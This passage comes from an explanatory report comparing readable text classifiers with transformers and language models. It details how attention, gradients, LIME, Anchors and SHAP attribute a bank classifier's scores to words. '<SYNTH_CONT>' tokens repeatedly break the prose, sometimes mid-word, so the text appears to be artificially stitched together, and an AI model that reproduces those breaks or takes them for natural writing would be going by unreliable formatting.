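RoBERTa's lead over the linear model depends on the task. It averages 11.6 points on the eight main sentiment datasets and 6.5 on the eleven main topic datasets. The topic lead falls to 3.3 points without tweets and short questions, the topic datasets with the shortest texts. Length seems to matter for sentiment too, since the lead is only 3 points on Yelp reviews but 14 on single sentences from film reviews. Misreading one "not" can decide the result in a short sentence but rarely changes it in a long review, which usually contains many words that express the same sentiment.

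The random forest scored lower than the linear support vector machine on all 22 datasets. A forest is also harder to read, as the previous section explained, so interpretability seems a poor reason for an institution to choose one for word counts. Boosted trees may have the same problem. On 50,000 film reviews, half of them for testing, Shanto and colleagues got 86.9% accuracy from LightGBM, 89.6% from a linear support vector machine and 93.0% from RoBERTa. RoBERTa made about 34 fewer errors per 1,000 reviews than the linear model, even though it read at most 128 tokens of each. Even with context, the error rate was 16.8% on reviews with complex negation and 18.9% on sarcastic ones, compared with 7.9% on ordinary reviews.

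### Legal, financial and regulatory texts

The gains are often smaller on official documents. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* sorts 16,000 US diplomatic cables into sensitive and non-sensitive. BERT classified 89.1% of them correctly, a linear support vector machine 86.4% and RoBERTa 85.9%, so the gain depended on which transformer was used. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) sorts passages by their role in a judgment and finds a similar pattern. A classifier using word counts scored 69 in macro-F1, compared with 71 for a transformer trained on legal text and 65 for a newer general-purpose transformer.

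Unreliable labels may also limit what any model can gain. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, tested eleven model configurations on the same 2,000 software bug reports. The best word-count model scored 48.9, while a fine-tuned transformer called CodeBERT scored 51.8 and a fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 52.6. The difference between CodeBERT and Llama 3 was within the margin of error. Earlier research on this kind of data found that about half of duplicate reports had different severity labels for the same problem.

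Even where a transformer is slightly more accurate, the readable words a simpler model relies on can help expose faults in the data, as they did in the tribunal study. Logistic regression on word counts scored 99% on the diplomatic cables while they still contained classification markings. Its score fell to 86.3% after the researchers removed the markings, and they then inspected the model's leading words to check that none remained. Watson and colleagues also retrained their models without the 200 giveaway phrases, and macro-F1 barely fell.

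Context improved accuracy more for financial complaints. In *Performance of diverse evaluation metrics in NLP-based assessment and text generation* (2025), logistic regression classified consumers' complaints with 59.8% accuracy from TF-IDF values and 65.8% from the embeddings of FinBERT, a transformer trained on financial text. The same switch raised a random forest's accuracy from 58.2% to 72.3%. But the embeddings aren't readable inputs, because their values don't each correspond to a term as TF-IDF values do.

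Using embeddings instead of word counts also makes some comparisons misleading. Han and colleagues report that XGBoost classified 42,000 medical device descriptions with 86% accuracy, a random forest with 84% and logistic regression with 82%. All three used BERT embeddings, so the results are weak evidence of how well word counts would do. The study also did not test a fine-tuned transformer. Its top accuracy, 88.3%, came from a different kind of neural network, and that figure is doubtful. Accuracy is the average share of each class that a model classifies correctly, weighted by class size, so it cannot exceed the largest share, which was 83% for this network.

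### Large language models as classifiers

An institution can also use zero-shot classification, which means describing the categories to a large language model and asking it to choose one without giving it any labelled examples. Han and colleagues tried this with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a separate sample of 1,000 devices, and both were right only about 46% of the time. Newer and larger models do much better on some tasks. In *NEPSEE* (2026), which tests sentiment in Nepali, a classifier using word counts scored 76.6 in macro-F1 and a fine-tuned transformer scored 87.7. Three commercial language models scored between 88.2 and 89.6 with no training examples, but the lead of the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, over the fine-tuned transformer was within the margin of error.

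These models have less of an advantage when topic words are enough to classify a text. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained naive Bayes on 10,000 news articles, and it sorted articles by topic with 89.1% accuracy. A zero-shot language model with 27 billion parameters got 89.0%, and one with a trillion got 87.0%. On Amazon reviews, naive Bayes got 88.2% and the language models about 98%, though Sada and colleagues warn that the language models may have seen those reviews in training. On less familiar sentiment data, naive Bayes scored higher, 81.7% to 73.0%. The researchers tested the language models on only 500 texts per task, so differences of two or three points mean little.

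*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) measures more directly how much these models depend on obvious words, using classifiers that look for anxiety in social media posts. A support vector machine on word counts had an F1 score of 78.1, and the language model GPT-5.6-luna had 80.6. When the researchers removed giveaway keywords, the scores fell to 63.2 and 72.0, so the gap grew from 2.5 points to 8.8. If a bank's customers rarely use the expected words, choosing word counts over a language model could therefore reduce accuracy much more than a test on keyword-rich messages would suggest.

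Transformers can also struggle with unfamiliar text. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish classifier for unsafe content, scored 91.1 on data like its training data, while a classifier based on word counts scored 86.8. On a different collection, the scores were 49.6 and 46.2. The transformer kept most of its lead, but both scores were too low to give much confidence in either classifier on such text.

Fine-tuning may not be worth the effort when labels are scarce. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), a study of sorting one person's emails, fine-tuned language models and a word-count model differed by at most six emails out of 135 with 100 or more labels. With 50 labels, the smaller language model did worse than always choosing the most common category. Sada and colleagues found that a small transformer overtook naive Bayes at roughly 250 labels on news topics and Amazon reviews, but never on newsgroup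 posts.

With enough labelled examples, a fine-tuned transformer is often as accurate as a prompted language model and much cheaper to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) recommends fine-tuned transformers as the default for tasks with fixed categories. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) finds that zero-shot language models do about as well as fine-tuned models overall, but that fine-tuned models beat most of them when labels follow specific guidelines, as with genre.

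### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues, mostly from structured data, that people can have an interpretable model without losing accuracy. For text, this holds fairly well when documents are long and have distinctive vocabulary, where a linear model may match a transformer or come within a few points of its accuracy. It doesn't hold for short texts or for tasks where meaning depends on how words combine.

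The comparisons may also understate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, because the linear models in them are too long for a person to read in full. The vocabulary for the newsgroup posts, for example, had 97,401 entries. A 40-word model that a compliance officer could check line by line would probably score lower, and an institution would need to measure the loss before deciding whether it was acceptable.

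A possible compromise is to have a language model produce readable features. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model writes a list of yes-or-no features and marks which ones each text has, and logistic regression then assigns each feature a weight. A bank could use a feature such as "the customer denies that a theft happened", which would cover "not stolen", "wasn't stolen" and many other phrasings with a single weight. Staff could check each yes-or-no answer against the message, but they couldn't see how the language model reached it.

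### Attention as an explanation

If an institution does use a transformer, the attention weights may offer a convenient explanation because the model already calculates them. Researchers disagree about whether these weights show which words mattered. Han, Lee and Lee cite two 2019 papers, by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and describe the debate as unresolved.

The small model above partly supports both views. In "card stolen", the token "stolen" splits its attention equally between itself and "card". Both words have a value of 0, so any other split would produce the same score, and the weight of 0.5 on "card" doesn't help explain that score. In "card not stolen", the weights do affect the score. If "stolen" attended equally to all three words, "not" would cancel only 1.1 of the 3 points. The score would rise from −1.5 to 0.4, and the model would wrongly flag the message.

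An attention weight therefore affects the output only through the value it multiplies. It also has no sign, so a weight of 0.91 on "not" doesn't show whether "not" raised or lowered the score. In later layers, the list for "not" already contains information from the other tokens, so a large weight on it may have little to do with the word itself. Rollout, a method that Han, Lee and Lee describe, combines the weights across layers to trace this mixing, but the combined weights still have no sign. An attention map may be a useful clue, but an institution that gives it to a customer as the reason for a decision needs separate evidence that it is faithful.

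### Gradients

Another way to look inside a transformer is to calculate its gradient, which is how quickly the score changes when one input changes slightly. Rule B shows why the gradient alone can mislead. In "card not stolen", changing "stolen" slightly has no effect because "not" has already cancelled it. Multiplying each word's gradient by its value gives 0 for "stolen", −3 for "not" and 0.5 for "card". These add up to −2.5, which is neither the score nor the change in score from an empty message.

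Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, which is a reference input such as an empty message, to the real one. For an input x, a baseline b and a score f, the attribution for feature j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + t(x − b)) dt

At a point t along the path, Rule B's gradient is 3(1 − t) for "stolen" and −3t for "not". Averaging these over t from 0 to 1 gives 1.5 for "stolen" and −1.5 for "not", and "card" gets its usual 0.5. The three values add up to 0.5, the rise from −2 for an empty message to −1.5 for the real one. For Rule A, the method returns the weights of 0.5, −1 and 3.

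The attributions depend on the baseline, though. If the baseline is "card stolen" instead of an empty message, "not" gets −3 and the other words get nothing. Both results are correct, but they compare the message with different baselines. With a transformer, the method also has to calculate an attribution for each number in a token's embedding and add these up to get the token's total. Most points along the path don't correspond to any real text, so the attributions partly reflect how the model responds to inputs it would never receive.

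Han, Lee and Lee's *Contrast-CAT* combines gradients with attention and compares the model's internal numbers for a text with those for texts of other classes. When BERT classified "It is very slow" as negative, an earlier gradient method failed to highlight "slow", while *Contrast-CAT* gave it the highest attribution. In tests on four sets of reviews, deleting the words that *Contrast-CAT* ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence more than deleting those ranked highest by other methods. But *Contrast-CAT* also uses a deletion test to discard weak attributions before averaging the rest, which gives it an advantage in that comparison.

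### Selected passages and written reasons

Developers can also design a model to show the passage it relies on, called a rationale. One part of the model selects a few words from the document, and another part classifies the document from those words alone. If the selector passes on only "card not stolen" from a long email, the compliance officer knows that the classifier did not see the rest.

This guarantee is useful, but it does not explain how the classifier used the words or why the selector chose them. Because the selector processes the whole email, training may lead it to predict the answer itself and choose words that signal that prediction to the classifier. For example, it might select a harmless "thanks" whenever other parts of the email suggest fraud. The classifier could then learn to treat "thanks" as a sign of fraud, and the rationale would omit the real evidence.

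Han and colleagues rate large language models as the most interpretable models in their study because they can write out their reasons in full sentences. These language models chose the wrong risk class more than half the time. Their reasons may help a regulator think about a device, but being readable makes them only plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense (convincing to people), not faithful (accurate about how the model reached its answer).

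### Features found inside the network

The numbers inside a transformer are hard to interpret individually, partly because each one can contribute to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network trained to separate these patterns. It has a dictionary of features, many more than there are numbers in the list for a token. It represents each list as a combination of a few of these features and reconstructs the original list from them. Researchers usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature might respond to complaints about theft, but this would not prove that the model uses it to detect fraud.

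Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions could identify the features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell positive film review sentences from negative ones. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the probes' scores.

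To check these attributions, the researchers increased 116 features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They ranked the features by SHAP and by measured effect, then compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Probe and method | Correlation for size of effect | Correlation for direction of effect |
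|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network probe, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP values had a weak but statistically detectable relationship with the size of the effects and no detectable relationship with their direction, so they could not reliably show whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's weights did better on direction but were little use for judging size. SHAP values for individual sentences also tracked direction better than averages over many sentences, but the correlation was only about 0.14 among active features.

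Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared SHAP with gradient methods on the neural network probe. The methods agreed with one another fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but all of them matched the measured effects poorly. Similar results from several methods are therefore not necessarily accurate.

The test compared SHAP explanations of the probes with measured effects on GPT-2's own output. For the linear probe, the SHAP values were mathematically exact, so the poor match does not mean that SHAP misdescribed the probe. The probe and GPT-2 may use the features differently. The results also come from one small model and one layer, and they were less stable with other samples of features.

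The readable features also did not preserve the accuracy that makes transformers attractive. The linear probe was right about 76% of the time. In Cunha and colleagues' benchmark, a linear support vector machine using only TF-IDF values scored 78.9 in macro-F1 on a similar set of film review sentences. Larger models may yield better features, but a bank that adopted this probe would have a more complicated system than a word-count model, with no clear gain in accuracy.

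## How LIME explains a text classification

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a classification by sending texts to the classifier and reading its outputs. Unlike attention weights, gradients and sparse autoencoders, it doesn't require access to the numbers inside a network, so it works the same way on a transformer, a random forest or a kernel support vector machine. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. In one of the paper's examples, an RBF support vector machine distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. That kind of model has no word weights to read, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

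### The algorithm

LIME explains a text classification in five steps. The defaults below come from the LIME library's documentation and from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020).

1. Make 5,000 variants of the text by deleting words at random. For each variant, the program picks how many different words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which. If it deletes "not", it deletes every "not" in the text.
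2. Run the classifier on each variant and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, using a limited number of words (ten by default).
5. Report that model's coefficients as the explanation.

The fit in step 4 is a weighted least-squares problem. LIME chooses the numbers w₀, w₁, w₂, … that minimise

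Σᵢ π(zᵢ) × (f(zᵢ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼz′ᵢⱼ)²

with at most K of the word coefficients different from zero. Here zᵢ is the i-th variant and f(zᵢ) is the classifier's output for it. The number z′ᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is still present in that variant and 0 if not. The coefficient wⱼ is the attribution for word j, and w₀ is a constant. The weight of a variant is

π(zᵢ) = exp(−D(x, zᵢ)² ÷ σ²)

where x is the original text, D measures the distance between the two texts, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as more words go missing. The library also adds a small L2 penalty on the coefficients. KernelSHAP, a way of computing SHAP values, solves a similar regression with different weights.

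With its default settings, LIME is only loosely local on text. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, a variant with half its words removed still gets a weight of 0.50, and one with nine-tenths removed gets 0.02.

### Two rules, several explanations

In log-odds, Rule A's score is a sum of one contribution per word, so a linear model can match it on every variant of "card not stolen". The errors are zero however LIME weights the variants, and LIME returns Rule A's own weights: 0.5 for "card", −1 for "not" and 3 for "stolen".

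In Rule B, "stolen" adds three points only when "not" is absent, so the rule is not a sum of this kind. If all eight subsets of the three words count equally, "stolen" adds 3 in half of the cases and nothing in the other half, so its coefficient is 1.5. The coefficient of "not" is −1.5, because it removes 3 only when "stolen" is present. The coefficients change if only the original and the three variants with one word deleted count. Deleting "stolen" then leaves the score at −1.5, so "stolen" gets 0, while deleting "not" raises the score to 1.5, so "not" gets −3.

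Changing the kernel width σ moves the explanation between these two extremes. The table uses a simple kernel in which each deleted word multiplies a variant's weight by e^(−1/σ²).

| Kernel width σ | Weight after one deletion | "stolen" in Rule B | "not" in Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.31 | −1.69 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.81 | −2.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −2.95 |
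| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

All of these rows are correct. The top row shows how the words behave on average across cut-down versions of the message, and the bottom row shows what would happen if the customer had left out one word. But a compliance officer who sees "stolen: +1.5" will probably reach a different conclusion about how the classifier treated the message than one who sees "stolen: 0". Because the scores depend on the kernel width, an explanation that doesn't state it is incomplete.

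With the library's default sampling and kernel, the weights for Rule B are different again, at about 1.2 for "stolen", −1.8 for "not" and 1.0 for "card", which is twice the true weight of "card". The original message is only one of the 5,000 variants, and every other variant that contains both "not" and "stolen" lacks "card". The fit therefore attributes some of the effect of avoiding the cancellation to "card". This particular distortion should matter much less in longer texts.

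LIME also normally explains probabilities, not log-odds, which makes even Rule A's attributions depend on the kernel. The conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear, so a word's effect on the probability depends on the score from the other words. With all eight subsets weighted equally, "stolen" gets 0.56, "not" gets −0.15 and "card" gets 0.08. With only the nearest variants, they get 0.55, −0.20 and 0.12.

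### What LIME recovers from simple models

Mardaoui and Garreau derived what LIME returns for classifiers simple enough that the right answer is known. They proved that with enough variants, the coefficients settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. Their proof offers little practical assurance because the number of variants it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. However, in their experiments on reviews of about 30 distinct words, the coefficients from 5,000 variants matched the theory well.

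If a classifier only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If the classifier checks whether several words are all present, LIME gives those words equal positive coefficients and the rest small ones. If the classifier accepts reviews that contain either "food" or both "about" and "everything", LIME gives all three words substantial coefficients, with the largest on "food".

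For a linear model on TF-IDF values, the coefficient of a word is approximately

1.36 × the model's weight for the word × the word's TF-IDF value.

The factor of 1.36 appears because this version of TF-IDF rescales each text's vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The factor is roughly the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words correctly. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for a very wide kernel, but it also fitted well at the default width.

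They also show that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model, apart from sampling noise. For a random forest that averages its trees' outputs, LIME's explanation is therefore the average of its explanations of the trees. This consistency is reassuring, but averaging doesn't recover the interactions missing from the explanation of each tree.

The analysis covers linear models and rules about word presence, not transformers, and it leaves out the step that limits the explanation to a few words. LIME also only deletes words, so it cannot show that a text scored low because an expected word was missing. Even for these simple models, the kernel width can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one example, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose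 the width.

### Anchors, and disagreement on easy cases

Anchors, a later method from the same three researchers, gives a rule instead of a list of coefficients. It looks for the shortest set of words that keeps the classifier's answer the same at least 95% of the time when other words are removed at random. This is a sampled version of the "smallest guarantee" question that Barceló and colleagues studied.

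For Rule B and "card not stolen", the anchor is "not", the smallest set of words that guarantees the prediction. For Rule A, which flags the message, the anchor is "card" and "stolen" together. "Stolen" alone isn't enough, because "not stolen" scores zero and isn't flagged. LIME gives "card" the smallest coefficient of the three words, yet Anchors includes it and omits "not". Both outputs are correct, but a reader shown only one could easily misjudge which words mattered.

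In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) found that LIME and Anchors gave different explanations for models simple enough to check. One classifier accepted a review if it contained either "good" or both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to each, while Anchors reported only "good".

Anchors can leave out a word that the classifier requires if the text repeats it often enough. One classifier required both "very" and "good", and Anchors correctly reported both for "Food is very very very very good!". With a fifth "very", Anchors dropped the word from the anchor. Anchors removes each occurrence separately with probability one half, so at least one "very" survives 94% of the time when there are four and 97% when there are five, which passes the 95% threshold. LIME removes all occurrences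 together and did not have this problem.

Lopardo and Garreau also compared LIME and Anchors with the true ranking of words in a logistic regression model. On three sets of reviews, the overlap score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for LIME and between 0.22 and 0.67 for Anchors. The test suits LIME because it scores how well a method finds the words with the largest contributions, while Anchors looks for a set of words sufficient for the prediction. The result supports using LIME to rank the words in a linear model, though anyone with access to the model could read the ranking from its weights.

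### How much the explanation varies between runs

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text and model can disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to this noise, but later measurements were less favourable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of running LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup posts classified by a naive Bayes model. For one post, every run chose the same three words ("crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom"). For others, the selection varied and often included uninformative words, so a stable explanation for one post is little evidence that LIME will be stable on another.

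Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation on BERT and two similar transformers. They kept the text and the model fixed, changed the number of variants from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% on a set of tweets, 84% on descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5% on film reviews, the longest texts. They also showed that small edits to a text could change its explanation. In a patient's description, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (from "joint pain") from third to eleventh place, although the predicted disease stayed the same.

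Percentages like these depend heavily on how researchers compare two lists of words. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. They attacked LIME's explanations of a small transformer by swapping words for near-synonyms, and counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell to a chosen threshold. The table gives the results for symptom descriptions at a threshold of 50%. The last column shows how many attacks still succeeded when they gave partial credit for synonyms, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" no longer counted as losing a word.

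| Similarity measure | Successful attacks | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau (position-by-position matches) | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index (shared words, ignoring order) | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (distance each word moved) | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, mostly the top few words | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, counting lower ranks more | 8% | 0% |

LIME therefore appears very fragile or fairly stable on the same texts, depending on the similarity measure. The researchers attribute the extreme result for Kendall's tau to LIME's ordinary run-to-run noise, which this measure picks up even when the attack has little effect. The last column may overstate LIME's stability, since the attacks were designed to beat the original measures and not the ones that allow for synonyms. The study also covers only one transformer and short texts. Film reviews would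 have taken about 125 days of continuous computing.

The choice of kernel can also make explanations unstable. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced instability in image explanations to a narrow kernel. With 20 image regions and the default width for images, a variant missing half its regions gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about two variants in 100,000 are missing one region or none. Almost all the variants have negligible weight, so the penalty on large coefficients pushes the explanation towards zero. Text LIME avoids this by using a much wider kernel, which makes it less local. In *LIPEx*, Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023) found that LIME's top words for BERT changed substantially when they excluded variants far from the original text. An analyst who narrows the kernel to get the bottom row of the table for Rule B may therefore need many more variants for a stable explanation.

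### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is to use more variants. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, deleting LIME's top word changed BERT's classification of newsgroup posts in 73% of cases with 1,000 variants and 78% with 5,000. More variants take longer, because the classifier has to process each one. With 5,000, explaining one post for all the possible categories took 113 seconds on average. The extra time may not always improve the explanation. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) found that going from 750 variants to 5,000 barely changed how much accuracy fell when the top word was deleted. For a message of up to 12 different words, a program can check every subset of the words instead of sampling, since there are at most 4,096.

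Researchers have also modified the sampling. *S-LIME* (2021) presents a version tested on a random forest trained on tumour measurements. It gave the same top four features in all 20 runs, while ordinary LIME had varied their order. Ordinary LIME remains popular for text despite its known instability, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026).

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, makes a run repeatable, so a second analyst can reproduce a customer's explanation during an audit. But it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. Another seed might have put a different word first, and an institution could try several seeds and keep the most convenient explanation. Running LIME with many seeds and reporting how much each coefficient varies would be more informative.

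Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling users how well the local model fits the classifier, and the library returns this as R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for. A low value is a useful warning. For Rule B with all subsets weighted equally, R² is 0.68, and the local model scores the customer's message −0.75 when the true score is −1.5. With only the four nearest variants, R² is 1, but four coefficients can fit any four scores exactly, so we can't learn anything about the interaction from it. The *LIME* page in the documentation for ELI5, another software library, also warns that a good fit may only mean that the neighbourhood was too small or too uniform to be interesting.

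None of this helps if the classifier behaves oddly on the variants. "Card stolen" is a natural message, but deleting words from a long complaint mostly produces broken text unlike anything in the training data. A word-count model treats this text as a list of words like any other, while a transformer may respond unpredictably. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent replacements instead. On film review sentences, the resulting attributions scored 0.68 for agreement with the words that people had marked as important, 34% higher than LIME's. This is evidence that the explanations are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. The choice of replacements also affects the explanation, as the kernel width does. In "card not stolen", replacing "not" with "was" would make "not" look decisive, while replacing it with "never" would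 make it look irrelevant.

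## How SHAP divides a score among words

LIME's attributions depend on a kernel width that nobody has a principled way to choose. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to avoid such arbitrary settings. They listed properties attributions should have and showed that Shapley values have them. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the features are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff.

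### An average over orders

Suppose the bank's classifier starts with an empty message and receives the words of "card not stolen" one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in score when it arrives. Under Rule A, the order makes no difference, so each word gets its weight in the rule: 0.5 for "card", −1 for "not" and 3 for "stolen". Under Rule B, "stolen" adds 3 points if it arrives before "not" and nothing if it arrives afterwards. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, which number six for three words.

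| Order of arrival (Rule B) | card | not | stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| card, not, stolen | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| card, stolen, not | 0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| not, card, stolen | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| not, stolen, card | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| stolen, card, not | 0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| stolen, not, card | 0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The averages add up to 0.5, the rise in score from an empty message to the customer's. The general formula for word i is

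φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With three words, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one word and 1/3 for the set of two. For "stolen" in Rule B, the sum is (1/3 × 3) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/3 × 0) = 1.5.

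### The properties that single it out

*The Explanation Game* (2019) lists the four properties that textbooks usually give:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the full score and the score with nothing present.
- Dummy: a word that never changes v gets zero.
- Symmetry: two words that always make the same difference get the same attribution.
- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each.

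Only Shapley values satisfy all four. Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list, and their most important addition is consistency. This requires that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the word's attribution must not fall. Split counts and gain fail this test, as the fever and cough example showed.

Lundberg and Lee also argued that symmetry followed from their other properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample. If a rule adds 3 points only when "card", "been" and "stolen" are all present, Shapley values give each word 1 point. A method that always adds the words in the same order gives all 3 points to the last one, yet it still satisfies Lundberg and Lee's properties. Adding symmetry back to the list of properties closes this gap.

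Other methods can satisfy similar lists of properties once features take continuous values. Integrated gradients gave the same numbers for Rule B as the table above, but they don't always agree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the smaller number. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs replace their baselines. Neither answer is obviously better, so the uniqueness result supports SHAP less strongly than it first appears to.

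### A share of the score is not the effect of a change

A customer who sees "stolen: +1.5" might expect the score to fall by 1.5 without that word. For Rule B, this is wrong.

| Word in "card not stolen" | SHAP value | Change in score if the customer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| card | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| not | −1.5 | +3 |
| stolen | 1.5 | 0 |

Deleting a word corresponds to one term in the Shapley formula, the one in which every other word is already present. That term has a weight of 1/3 here, and the rest of the average comes from shorter messages that the customer did not write. For an additive model such as Rule A, all the terms for a word are equal, so its SHAP value is the effect of deleting it, with the sign reversed.

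*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same mistake is possible with a single feature. Its example model scores people by 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2, and since the average score is 0, the SHAP value for x is +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it.

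SHAP values add up exactly, which can also give an analyst false confidence. For Rule B, they reproduce the scores of the empty message and the full one. But for a message that contains only "stolen", adding that word's value to the starting score gives −0.5, while Rule B's score is 1. With LIME, an analyst could at least detect errors of this kind from the R².

### What "absent" means

The formula needs a score for every partial set of words, but a classifier only accepts complete inputs, so the developer must choose what replaces each absent word. For a word-count model, setting the count to zero is natural because that is how the model represents a message without the word.

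A transformer makes this harder. Deleting a token moves the later ones to new positions and requires splitting the text into tokens again, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out. Its tests leave the token in place and stop the rest of the model from attending to it. Another option is to substitute a mask token, a placeholder with no meaning of its own. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) prefers this to a list of zeros or of average values, which the model may process as information, and argues that a mask token avoids the problem. That seems plausible for BERT, whose training texts contained mask tokens, but less so for a model that has rarely or never seen one. Masking every token may not produce a neutral starting point. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes a transformer that averages its numbers over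 all tokens and favoured some classes even when every token was masked.

Zero can be an arbitrary baseline even for simple features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares two versions of a linear model that give identical predictions. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the developer codes men as 0, but −10 if the developer codes them as 1.

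Analysts often avoid choosing a single baseline by filling in absent features from real data. The interventional method, also called marginal, takes their values from randomly chosen messages, regardless of which words are present. Suppose that among the bank's 10,000 messages, 5,000 contain "card", 2,000 contain "not", 100 contain "stolen" and five contain both "not" and "stolen". The attributions for "card not stolen" then change as follows.

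| | Rule A, compared with an empty message | Rule A, compared with the bank's messages | Rule B, compared with an empty message | Rule B, compared with the bank's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −2 | −1.92 | −2 | −1.72 |
| card | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| not | −1 | −0.80 | −1.5 | −1.21 |
| stolen | 3 | 2.97 | 1.5 | 1.19 |

"Card" loses half its credit because half of all messages contain it, while "stolen" keeps nearly all of its credit under Rule A because it is rare. Unlike LIME, SHAP can also give credit to words missing from a message. When Rule A scores "card stolen", the absence of "not" gets +0.2, because "not" lowers the score of an average message by 0.2 points.

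The conditional method fills in absent features from messages that share the words already in the set. In the bank's data, 20% of all messages contain "not", but only 5% of those with "stolen" do. If "stolen" is in the set and "not" isn't, the interventional method fills in "not" 20% of the time, and the conditional method does so 5% of the time. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but used interventional ones in practice because they are much easier to estimate.

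### Credit for a word the model ignores

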